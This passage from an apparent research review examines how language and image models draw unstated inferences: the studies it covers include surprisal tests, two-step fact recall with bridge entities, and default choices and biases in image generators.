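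Uchida, Lair and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms for Human Inference Processing*, tried to match two kinds of model, 22 static and 23 contextual, with automatic and strategic inference. A static model has one fixed list of numbers for each word, and the researchers averaged the lists for a text's words to represent the text. A contextual model, such as BERT, computes a new list for a word in each context.

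One test came from an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues. In one passage, Elizabeth is waiting at a junction when a car drives through a red light, and a moment later she hears a terrible "crash". If "policeman" replaces "crash", the sentence makes no sense but the word still fits the scene, while "conductor" fits neither the sentence nor the scene. In human readers, the earlier sentences reduce the N400 response to "policeman". Uchida and colleagues treat this as automatic inference because participants were not asked to make inferences.

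The other test came from McKoon's work with probe words. In one sentence, a debutante owes her mother a letter, picks up some paper and sits down. The control sentence has many of the same words, but there she "lettered in sports" and often has her name in the paper. People take longer to say that "write" did not appear in the first sentence. For a model, the score was

score = similarity("write", first sentence) − similarity("write", control sentence),

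where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A model passed if the score was reliably above zero across 32 pairs.

Uchida and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 static models passed McKoon's test, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that only the contextual models succeed on it. The same number passed Metusalem's test. The contextual models scored higher on both tests, and the static models did relatively worse on McKoon's, so the two kinds of model differ in degree.

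Averaging ignores word order and can't represent who did what, so the static models must have passed because of the few words that differ between the sentences. The control was evidently not a perfect match. "Letter", for instance, is probably closer to "write" than "lettered in sports" is. This doesn't prove that people responded to the same differences, but it makes averaged word lists a convenient lexical baseline. A larger model should beat that baseline before anyone credits it with an inference on such pairs.

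The classification of McKoon's test as strategic is also doubtful. Participants only had to say whether a word had appeared in the sentence, which they could do correctly without inferring anything, although Uchida and colleagues argue that the question required inference. Inferring that the debutante wrote a letter made the task harder. McKoon and Ratcliff used such tests to find out what readers infer without a special strategy. Metusalem's participants answered a comprehension question after each passage, so their reading wasn't entirely free of a task either.

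The distinction between automatic and strategic inferences has no counterpart in the model experiments, because both tests compared a text with a word and neither gave the models an additional task. The results may show that some inferences depend more on word order and context than others, but that dependence doesn't make an inference strategic. For example, readers seem to connect "the criminal" with "burglar" automatically, even though they have to follow the story to do so.

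### Reasons a sentence does not state

More recent work studies inferences that readers tend to draw but don't need in order to understand the text. Most people who read "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" will infer that she detests them *because* they are arrogant and rude. The sentence would make sense without this inference, just as "Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla" makes sense without a reason. The inference is therefore elaborative, although it is the kind of explanation that constructionists expect readers to look for.

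Pan and Kehler's 2025 paper *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?* tested whether models infer an unstated reason, using 60 sets of four sentences. In one set, Melissa either "detests" or "babysits" the children, who either are arrogant and rude or live in La Jolla. Only the sentence in which she detests the arrogant and rude children suggests a reason, namely that she detests them because of how they behave. The verb and the description each also appear in a sentence that doesn't suggest this, which controls for the effect of the individual words.

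For open models, Pan and Kehler measured the probability of the continuation ", and I don't know why", which should be lower if the model has already inferred why. In four versions of Llama 3.2, two of them with pretraining only, the probability was lower when the children were described as "arrogant and rude" than when the description was "live in La Jolla". If the logarithms in their analysis are natural, as in their companion paper, it was between a third and just over half as high. When Melissa only babysat the children, the same change of description had little effect. The much older GPT-2 did not show this pattern.

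This is good evidence for an unprompted inference, since nobody asked the models for a reason. The words "I don't know" might make a model look for something unknown, but that would apply equally to all four sentences. The models have one to three billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Pan and Kehler couldn't get the necessary probabilities for three GPT models, so they asked the models directly whether the sentence explained why Melissa detested (or babysat) the children. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered yes almost only for the expected combination of verb and description. GPT-3.5 showed the same tendency but also answered yes for many descriptions that explained nothing. These answers show that the models can recognise the reason when asked, a weaker result than the one from the small Llama models.

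A second experiment tested whether models anticipate a reason before reading it. In "Melissa detests the children of the musician who", the next word could be "are", about the children, or "is", about the musician. English readers usually prefer the nearer noun, here the musician. But "detests" makes them expect an explanation, which will probably concern the children. Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Investigating the use of pragmatic inferences*, cite an earlier study in which people chose the farther noun 36.5% of the time with verbs like "babysits" and 50.6% of the time with verbs like "detests".

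All four Llama models shifted toward the farther noun, though they still preferred the nearer one. The shift multiplied the odds of choosing the farther noun by between 1.5 and 2.1 in the models, compared with about 1.8 in people. The materials and tasks were different, so the close agreement may be partly luck. GPT-2 again showed no significant effect.

When the GPT models were prompted to choose between "is" and "are", only GPT-4 showed the effect. GPT-4o had almost always identified the reason correctly when asked, but the verb did not significantly affect its choice. One explanation is that GPT-4o can find a reason when asked but doesn't anticipate one. Another, from Pan and Kehler, is that choosing between listed options requires a model to reason about language, and its choice may not match the probabilities it uses when continuing a text.

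Another test uses words like "because" and "although", which tell a reader how two statements are related. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) combined them with invented words, so that models couldn't rely on facts from their training. If somebody prefers wugs to daxes because they love leafy vegetables, a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. The same follows if they prefer wugs *although* they hate leafy vegetables. Across 17 models, accuracy was generally above chance for causes and for the order of events, but only at chance for "although" and similar words. Models trained to reason were the most accurate, but they also did poorly with "although".

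This rules out association between "wug" and vegetables, but every item contained a direct question. Many readers of the spray-can text seem to have worked out what "because" implied only when asked. We can't tell from these results whether the models that succeeded also draw the inference only when asked.

### What a needless remark implies

People also draw inferences from a speaker's choice to mention something. Suppose a friend reports that Anahita thanked her boss and adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" A listener may infer that Anahita usually doesn't mean it. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied such inferences with about 900 people and ten language models.

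In the main experiment, people rated how likely Anahita is to mean it when she thanks her boss, after reading a conversation with or without a remark that she meant it. When the remark was emphatic, people rated ordinary events like this as less typical of the person, especially if that inference put her in a bad light. When it was a plain "She meant it", they tended to rate them as more typical. When the remark reported something unusual, such as Anahita being in tears, people concluded that it was more common for her than they had thought, with or without the emphasis.

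The researchers tested 28 configurations, each combining a model with a method of obtaining its ratings. The emphatic remark both lowered the typicality ratings of ordinary events and raised those of unusual ones in only six configurations. Four of these six used large models with chain of thought.

The models had trouble partly with the background knowledge that the inference requires. To find the remark odd, a model has to know that people normally mean it when they thank their boss, but most models often disagreed with people about which events were likely. Their ratings were also inconsistent when the researchers changed a question from one about people in general to one about a named person in a short conversation. Only GPT-5.4 with chain of thought gave the same rating more than 80% of the time for both ordinary and unusual events.

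Comparing the ratings with and without the remark is a good control because only the remark differs. It shows that the remark changes the answer, but not whether the change happens before the question is asked. Even the surprisal method included a rating such as "Unlikely" in the input and measured how well the event fitted that rating. These models often needed chain of thought, which suggests that they mostly drew the inference strategically, if at all.

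### A surprisal test for the Sharon story

Most of the controls that psychologists developed for human readers have a counterpart for language models.

| Problem | Control with human readers | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| A later question prompts the inference | Measure reading time or the N400 during the story | Measure surprisal or hidden states before any question |
| The test word prompts the inference | Require an answer within about 300 milliseconds | Use surprisal, which the model computes before it processes the word |
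| Related words produce the effect | Use a control text with nearly the same words | Use the same control, and compare with averaged word lists |
| A repeated word makes a sentence easier | Repeat the word without introducing the thing, as with Horace's fondness for beer | Use the same control |
| Participants expect certain questions | Hide the purpose of the test or vary the questions | Use one story per session, with no mention of questions |
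| Participants tend to say "yes" | Include stories whose answer is "no" | Do the same, or avoid questions |
| Participants know the material | Recruit new people | Write new stories, because training data may include published ones |

The Sharon story can illustrate how to combine them. The researcher gives the model two sentences and measures the surprisal of "Blood" as the first word of a third, such as "Blood clouded the water." The word comes first because an opening like "Her foot was still" could lead the model back to the glass, and it might draw the inference only then. The surprisal values below are invented.

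| Version | The first two sentences | Surprisal of "Blood" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Sharon cut her foot on a piece of glass. She called desperately for help. | 9 bits |
| Bridging | Sharon stepped on a piece of glass. She called desperately for help. | 10 bits |
| Elaborative | Sharon stepped on a piece of glass. She had been looking for her watch. | 13 bits |
| Same words | Sharon stepped over a piece of glass. Her brother was drifting out to sea, and she called desperately for help. | 14 bits |

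The most important comparison is between the bridging and same-words versions. Both contain the glass, the stepping and the desperate call, but only the bridging version suggests an injury. The difference is 14 − 10 = 4 bits, so "Blood" is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely in the bridging version. The bridging version is also only one bit away from the explicit version, which states the cut. If this pattern held across many stories, it would be good evidence that the model had inferred the injury by the end of the second sentence without being asked.

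If the same-words version also came out at 10 bits, the words alone could account for the effect. If the bridging version came out at 14 bits, there would be no sign of the inference. If the elaborative version also came out at 10 bits, the model probably inferred the cut as soon as Sharon stepped on the glass, before the call for help made that inference necessary.

High surprisal in the elaborative version is harder to interpret. Surprisal depends on what the text is likely to mention next, and once a story has moved on to a lost watch, the next sentence will probably be about the watch. The model might have inferred the cut and still assign a low probability to a sentence about blood. A probe on the hidden state would be a better test for the inference in this version.

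The brother causes a similar problem in the same-words version, because the next sentence may well be about him. A researcher could deal with this by varying two details independently, as Pan and Kehler did with Melissa. Sharon steps either on or over the glass, and the story either mentions the brother or doesn't. Stepping on the glass should make "Blood" more likely in both cases, but the increase should be larger when nothing else explains the call for help. If the increase were 4 bits without the brother and 1 bit with him, neither the glass nor a change of subject could explain that difference on its own.

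This test requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models. Without those probabilities, a researcher can have the model continue each version a few hundred times and count how often the next sentence mentions a wound. This measure is cruder, but it still doesn't require asking the model whether Sharon cut her foot.

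## Joining two facts through an unstated third

A model reading a story like Sharon's might infer a cut, a wound or only that something bad has happened, so it is hard to say exactly what it should infer. In studies of how models combine facts, the missing step is easier to specify because it is usually one particular thing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can work out that the animal is a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Researchers call the spider, which the sentence never mentions, the bridge entity because it links the two facts.

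Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write each fact as an entity, a relation and a second entity. They treat the relation as a function that returns the second entity when given the first. If e₁ is webs, r₁ is "the animal that spins", e₂ is the spider and r₂ is "the number of legs on", then

e₂ = r₁(e₁)

e₃ = r₂(e₂) = r₂(r₁(e₁)),

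where e₃ is the answer, 8. Answering such a question is two-step recall, or "two-hop reasoning" in most of the literature. The notation describes the question and not how a model answers it. A model could find e₂ and then apply r₂, or it could have learned the whole combination as a single fact.

A bridge entity differs slightly from a bridging inference in reading. To make sense of two sentences, Haviland and Clark's readers had to assume that the picnic supplies included beer, but nobody asked them about it. Here the question itself depends on the spider. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model would have thought of a spider if a story had merely mentioned an animal that spins webs.

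### Ruling out shortcuts

A model doesn't need the bridge entity if it associates the answer directly with the first entity. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono probably occur together in many texts, so a model might complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without identifying John Lennon. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) checked for this by deleting parts of the question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", the question was dropped for that model. Of the 82,020 initial questions, between 10% and 14% were dropped, depending on the model. The share dropped is probably much higher among the questions a model can answer, because the filter only catches questions where the model gave the right answer.

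This filter would miss some shortcuts. If the training data included a sentence about the wife of the man who sang "Imagine", the model might recall it only when given the complete question. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the filter can't control which facts occurred together in training.

A stricter method is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The successes are good evidence of two-step recall, since no earlier text could have linked the invented fact to the answer. The failures are harder to interpret, because models may store facts from brief extra training differently from facts learned in pretraining.

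*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on real facts in combinations that nobody is likely to have written down, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The bridge entity is 86 and the answer is radon. A model that always gave the most common answer to a type of question would score below 5%. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-step questions correctly, but every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

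The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depended on adding the numbers 1 to 300 to the prompt, between the question and the answer. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. The numbers are unrelated to Tesla or radon, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) read unstated intermediate values from the hidden states at such filler tokens in two large open models. "Without chain of thought" therefore covers both an immediate answer and one that follows hundreds of filler tokens.

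### Early searches for the bridge entity

In early 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for bridge entities inside three LLaMA-2 models. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They took the hidden state at the end of the song title and applied the logit lens, which gave a recall score:

recall = log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

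They then changed the prompt to describe somebody else, replacing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). Most of the words stayed the same, so the comparison partly controls for wording. At the best layer, the original prompt scored higher than the changed one in 71–78% of cases when they replaced the song and 63–76% when they replaced the relation, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest model had the highest percentage in both comparisons.

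To test whether the models used the bridge entity, the researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that raised the recall score fastest, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 61–65% of cases, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The two effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. This adds little to the separate results, because two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time. These figures are averages, and the rates varied widely between types of question. When a prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for its president, each effect appeared in more than 80% of cases at every model size.

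Biran and colleagues used a different technique, Patchscopes. They copied the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into a placeholder in a second prompt, after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model continued by describing John Lennon, they concluded that the copied state had encoded him. The method can find entities that the logit lens misses in early layers. However, the copied state passes through more layers in the second prompt, so the model may partly identify the performer during that second pass.

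In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17. Across six models, the researchers found the bridge entity for 46–75% of the questions a model answered correctly and for 41–78% of those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. The bridge entity's presence was therefore a poor predictor of a correct answer.

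Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes find the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. They tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to retrieve that fact. This repaired up to 66% of the wrong answers. But they counted an answer as repaired if copying between any pair of layers corrected it, so the figure is an upper limit on how many failures happened because the model found the bridge entity too late.

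### Swapping the spider for an ant

A more direct test is to replace the bridge entity and see whether the answer changes to match. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this test on the question about webs. "Spider" appeared in Claude's J-space, and replacing only that with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are hard to explain by a direct association between "webs" and 8, because "webs" was still in the prompt.

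The pattern for "spider" might already contain some "8", and the pattern for "ant" some "6", in which case the swap would have replaced the answer itself. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping bridge entities took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers, which suggests that Claude identifies the animal before the number of legs.

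The Jacobian lens might also have found a pattern that can change the answer but isn't Claude's main representation of the animal. The researchers therefore built a second representation of each bridge entity without the lens. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied the same entity in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average across all entities. About 10–15% of the variation in this representation lay in the J-space. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, and swapping the rest did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the rest but held the entity's J-space part at its original values, the rate fell to 6%.

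These controls don't show whether Claude normally relies on the spider concept. It could have both a shortcut and a two-step route, and inserting an ant might make the answer come from the two-step route. The removal experiments make this less likely, because a shortcut that bypassed the J-space should have kept working, yet accuracy on these questions fell almost to zero. But the removal could also have taken out other concepts that the questions needed, such as legs.

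Two-step recall also requires the second step to work with any suitable entity, however the model arrived at it. One experiment tested this with entities the prompt did name, using the country and number swaps mentioned earlier along with swaps of months and animals. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space.

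### Longer chains

In these two-step experiments, the bridge entity usually came before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to test whether this order holds for questions with up to four steps. It held for two-step questions but reversed for four-step questions in Llama 3 8B. There, the final answer first became readable around layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question, while the first bridge entity became readable around layer 5.6, at the end of the words naming the starting entity.

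Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from the end of the chain, and that later attention steps select among them. So an answer readable at layer 4 may be only one of several candidates, and the model may still need the bridge entities to choose it.

Patchscopes results from such early layers are also noisy, and a plausible guess could look like early recall. The reversed order remained in Llama 3 after the researchers filtered out doubtful outputs. In GPT-J, an older and smaller model, the final answer to four-step questions did not appear before the first bridge entity. The reversed order is a good reason not to assume that a model works through a long chain one layer at a time, but it doesn't undermine the evidence about spiders and ants.

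### Knowing both facts and still failing

Researchers can study failures more cleanly in small models whose training data they control. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on facts about meaningless symbols. The model saw every fact individually but only some in two-step combinations. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as a second step during training, but never otherwise.

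Suppose, for example, that the model had learned "spiders have eight legs" both separately and in combination with other facts, but "crabs have ten legs" only separately. It could then answer a new question that required identifying the spider first, but not one that required identifying the crab. Yet the model represented the bridge entity (the spider or crab in this example) by layer 5, even for facts it had never seen combined. When the researchers replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact, the model, late in training, usually still answered correctly. The lower layers had evidently learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

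The model inferred the bridge entity, but this had no effect on its answer because its upper layers had not learned to look up facts about an entity. Recalling single facts does not teach them to do this, since the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. Zhang and colleagues made the model run the same four layers twice, so that the layers that stored the facts could also process the bridge entity. The model then answered all the types of question it had previously failed.

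Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit in ordinary language. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy but scored about 1% on questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The researchers then added training sentences that combined two facts about some of the people. Accuracy on test questions rose to as much as 76% for these people but stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. Sentences that named the friend didn't help unless the training also included sentences that left the name out.

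Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations for particular people, not a general way to combine facts. If so, even the 76% may partly reflect shortcuts. Greenblatt's combinations were new, but his results don't contradict this, because famous people and chemical elements appear in many other combined facts in the training data. The training data had no such combinations for the invented facts that larger models failed to combine.

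How developers arrange training documents may matter too. To save computation, they often pack several documents into one training sequence. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia articles and then asked questions that required facts from more than one article. Gemma 2 2B answered 58.6% correctly after training on one article at a time, 64.6% with four articles per sequence and 57.7% with ten. Packing helped only if the model could attend across articles and the researchers regrouped the articles on each pass through the data.

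The models wrote out the relevant articles before answering, so the bridge entity was usually in the text, and this isn't evidence about hidden two-step recall. The researchers also packed together articles that belonged to the same question, so the models may have learned which articles go together. With four articles per sequence, Gemma needed about 2.8 million documents to finish training instead of 1.6 million, and the extra documents may explain part of the gain.

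### When only examples suggest the bridge

In all these questions, the prompt describes the bridge entity or names a relation that leads to it. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) removed that clue by using lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the right continuation was "Ottawa". A country links each pair, but the prompt doesn't name the country or say that the second city is its capital. This is closer to bridging in reading, because the model has to work out what connects the items. Gemma 2 27B did well when it had 20 examples.

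The researchers tested whether the model identified the country by copying part of its computation from one prompt to another. The first prompt paired universities with telephone codes and ended with a Swiss university. The second paired cities with capitals and ended with Birmingham. Each attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the researchers copied the output of only two. If those heads encoded the country, the model should answer the second prompt with "Bern", which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

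In transplants of this kind, the expected capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and reached the top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the transplant, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads must therefore have carried something like "Switzerland", independently of whether the prompt called for a code or a capital. The effect grew with the number of examples and was much weaker in the 2B version of the model.

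### Is two-step recall automatic?

Claude can identify the spider without writing anything down, so the inference is automatic in the sense that it needs no chain of thought. It still depends on the J-space, so it isn't automatic if the word means independent of the J-space. Changing the J-space's contents changes the answer, and removing them destroys it. The question requires the inference, so it isn't unprompted either.

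The word order of these prompts makes it hard to tell whether models identify a bridge entity when the prompt doesn't require it. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", "mother" comes first, so identifying the singer is already useful when the model reaches the song title. A better test would inspect the hidden state at the title in a sentence such as "The singer of 'Superstition' walked into a shop". Replacing "singer" with "plagiarist" would again show how much the title alone contributes. If Stevie Wonder appeared in the hidden state only in the "singer" version, the model would have identified him unprompted.

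## What image generators add to a short description

A sentence about somebody stirring coffee can leave out the spoon, and readers may never think of one, but a picture has to show something in the cup or a hand hiding it. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the similar example of a monkey cutting a cake, which implies a cutting instrument but not which one. The paper is conceptual rather than experimental, and it lists many other gaps that an image generator has to fill. "A man counting money in a car" doesn't name a country, but the banknotes, the number plate and the side of the steering wheel all depend on it.

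Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways of handling such gaps. A generator can keep the picture as vague as the text, for example by drawing "a boss" as a stick figure or from behind. It can also produce several pictures that cover different readings, such as a varied set of bosses. They expect the second to be more practical because many ambiguities have no visual equivalent. For example, a picture of a man picking up a bat can hardly leave open whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

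A video generator also has to fill gaps in time. A reader can leave open whether a falling vase breaks, but a clip that runs for another two seconds usually has to show what happens.

### Inference, forced choice and habit

A forced choice is a detail the picture has to include, like the colour of the coffee cup. A generator makes an inference if it chooses that detail based on what the whole prompt implies. It follows a habit if it adds something because similar training pictures often contained it, whether or not this prompt supports it. A detail can be both a forced choice and a habit, as when the cup has to have some colour and the generator always makes it white.

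*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) counts any attribute that the prompt doesn't imply as a hallucination. One of its examples is a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white. The definition is too strict for a single picture, since every cake must have some shape and colour. It is reasonable to object when a generator always draws the same kind of cake, but that pattern is visible only across many pictures.

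*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which is about keeping unwanted objects out of pictures, pairs short prompts with things they don't mention. The pairs include footprints for a person walking in snow, which follow from the prompt; balloons for a birthday party, which are plausible; and grass for a child blowing soap bubbles, which the prompt doesn't suggest at all. But a generator could have learned to add all three from photographs, so their presence alone is weak evidence of inference.

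A better test would count how often the item appears over many pictures, then compare that count with the count for a prompt that uses similar words but doesn't imply the item (a lexical baseline) and with what people expect to see. Suppose a researcher generates 100 pictures of "a woman stirring her coffee" and 100 of "a woman holding her coffee, her scarf stirring in the breeze". All the numbers below are invented.

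| Detail | Stirring coffee | Similar words | People who expect it when she stirs her coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spoon | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| A white cup | 94% | 93% | 60% |
| The woman faces left | 51% | 48% | 50% |

When she stirs the coffee, the spoon appears about as often as people expect and 70 percentage points more often than with the other prompt. The standard error of that difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05, or 5 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The white cup is equally common with both prompts and more common than people expect, so it seems to be a default. Each image has to show her facing some direction, and no direction is clearly more common.

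If an image generator draws a spoon when given the phrase "stirring her coffee", it may simply have learned to associate that phrase with spoons. Prompts are therefore more informative when what they imply conflicts with the usual picture. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022) tested "An old man is talking to his parents", and none of the pictures showed him with two even older people.

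The similar-words prompt also guards against the opposite error, where a generator draws something just because the prompt mentions it. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) tests for this error with prompts describing, for example, a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene" and a runner who is as fast as a cheetah.

### Common sense in pictures

In *Commonsense-T2I Challenge*, Fu, He and colleagues (2024) built 150 pairs of prompts that differ slightly but should produce visibly different pictures, such as a lightbulb with electricity and a lightbulb without it. They estimated how many of ten pictures should show the expected result, and dropped examples with estimates below seven. A generator gets credit for a pair only if both pictures are right, so one that always draws a glowing bulb scores zero on the lightbulb pair. One that chooses at random between a lit and an unlit bulb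 would score 25% on average.

In human evaluation, DALL-E 3 scored 48.92%, Stable Diffusion XL 24.92% and the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 18.83%. The Stable Diffusion scores are no better than choosing randomly between the two outcomes, though the models could also have failed by drawing neither. DALL-E 3 mostly succeeded with animals and plants. It failed more often when a common object was in an unusual state, such as an unlit bulb or fully melted ice cream.

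These models are now old, and newer benchmarks use different tasks. *WISE* (2025) has 1,000 prompts that require knowledge of culture, time, place or science, including one for a candle in space. *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) includes a prompt for iron filings around a magnet, where the filings should form curves between the poles.

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison for separating inference from habit. It uses 1,092 scenarios, each written in three versions. The first follows ordinary rules, the second changes a rule and describes the result, and the third changes the rule but leaves the generator to work out the result. A generator that relies on habits learned from ordinary photographs should fail on the third version. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from Gemini 3 Pro, one of two AI judges.

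| Model | Ordinary rule | Changed rule, result stated | Changed rule, result unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL with chain of thought | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The best models do fairly well even when they have to work out an unfamiliar result, which is good evidence that they can do more than reproduce common pictures. Nano Banana Pro's score falls by 0.17 when the rule changes and by only another 0.09 when the prompt also leaves out the result, so much of the difficulty seems to come from drawing something unusual, even when the prompt describes it. The second drop is harder to interpret for weaker models, because a model that can't draw the result from a description will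 fail whether or not it could have inferred it.

The scores also include partial credit, some of it for general picture quality, so a model that ignores the changed rule can still score above zero. The other judge, Qwen3-VL, gave Nano Banana Pro 0.67 and 0.59 for the two changed-rule versions but also ranked it first on both.

In another experiment, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of the relevant objects or attributes with descriptions. On prompts that changed a rule and stated the result, this raised all ten open models' scores by 0.01 to 0.09. Familiar nouns probably lead models to draw familiar pictures, but the small gains suggest that the nouns explain only part of the problem.

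### Three places where a gap can be filled

Many image generators work in stages. A language model may first rewrite the prompt with more detail. A text encoder then turns the words into lists of numbers, and an image generator draws from them. Usually the last stage is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. In outline,

picture = generator(encoder(rewriter(prompt)), noise).

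Each stage could supply the missing information or lose it, so if the finished picture shows a glowing bulb "without electricity", the mistake could have happened at any stage.

| Stage | How it could lead to a glowing bulb | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | It doesn't mention that the bulb is dark | Read the rewritten prompt |
| Text encoder | It produces almost the same numbers with and without electricity | Test whether a probe can tell the two apart |
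| Image generator | It draws a glowing bulb although the numbers describe a dark one | Check the numbers, then change them and see whether the picture changes |

A correct picture is just as ambiguous, because the image generator may have used the fact that a bulb needs electricity, or the rewriter may have added a dark bulb to the prompt.

Fu and colleagues found evidence of problems at more than one stage. DALL-E 3's score fell from 48.92% to 34.00% when they instructed it not to rewrite the prompts, so the rewriter had apparently supplied some of the inferences. But in one case, the picture was wrong even though the rewritten prompt specified that no glow came from the bulb. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) also reports that a generator can fail even when the expanded prompt states the correct inference.

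Fu and colleagues compared the numbers that CLIP, the text encoder in many Stable Diffusion models, produced for the two prompts in each pair. Models tended to do badly when the numbers were similar. This suggests that the encoder sometimes loses the difference between the prompts, but the evidence is only a correlation, and those pairs may also be harder to draw.

Researchers can study the last stage by keeping the encoder's output fixed and changing only the noise. If a woman's hair colour varies from picture to picture, the image generator must have determined it. If her hair is always brown, the encoder's output may have specified brown, or the image generator may have a strong tendency to produce it. Telling these apart requires looking inside the generator. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) describes prompts for this purpose that deliberately leave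 out details such as gender, hair colour and time of day.

### Who appears when the prompt says "a person"

Image generators can often hardly avoid choosing a gender and ethnicity when they draw a realistic person. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 on four prompts that specify neither, such as "a person" and "someone". Both models had strong defaults for gender, race and skin tone, but the defaults differed. The difference is hard to explain as an inference from the words, because both models received the same prompts.

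Activities and surroundings also affect the gender of the people shown. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) found that a person playing music was usually male, while reading and the colour pink made female figures more likely.

*DIMCIM* (2025) separates what a model draws by default from what it can draw on request. One older model drew few coloured refrigerators by default but could draw them when the prompt asked for a colour. For a model whose training data the researchers knew, the variety of its default pictures correlated strongly with what the training images showed, as one would expect if the defaults are habits learned in training.

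Some defaults also interfere with explicit requests. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three prompts for each scene: one that leaves an attribute open, one that asks for the stereotype and one that asks for its opposite. Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of the pictures from open prompts and the opposite in 5%. The researchers had kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes where Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so these figures don't describe ordinary prompts. Before that selection, about a third of the scenes leaned that way. A second AI judge put the 52% and 5% figures at 37% and 3.5%.

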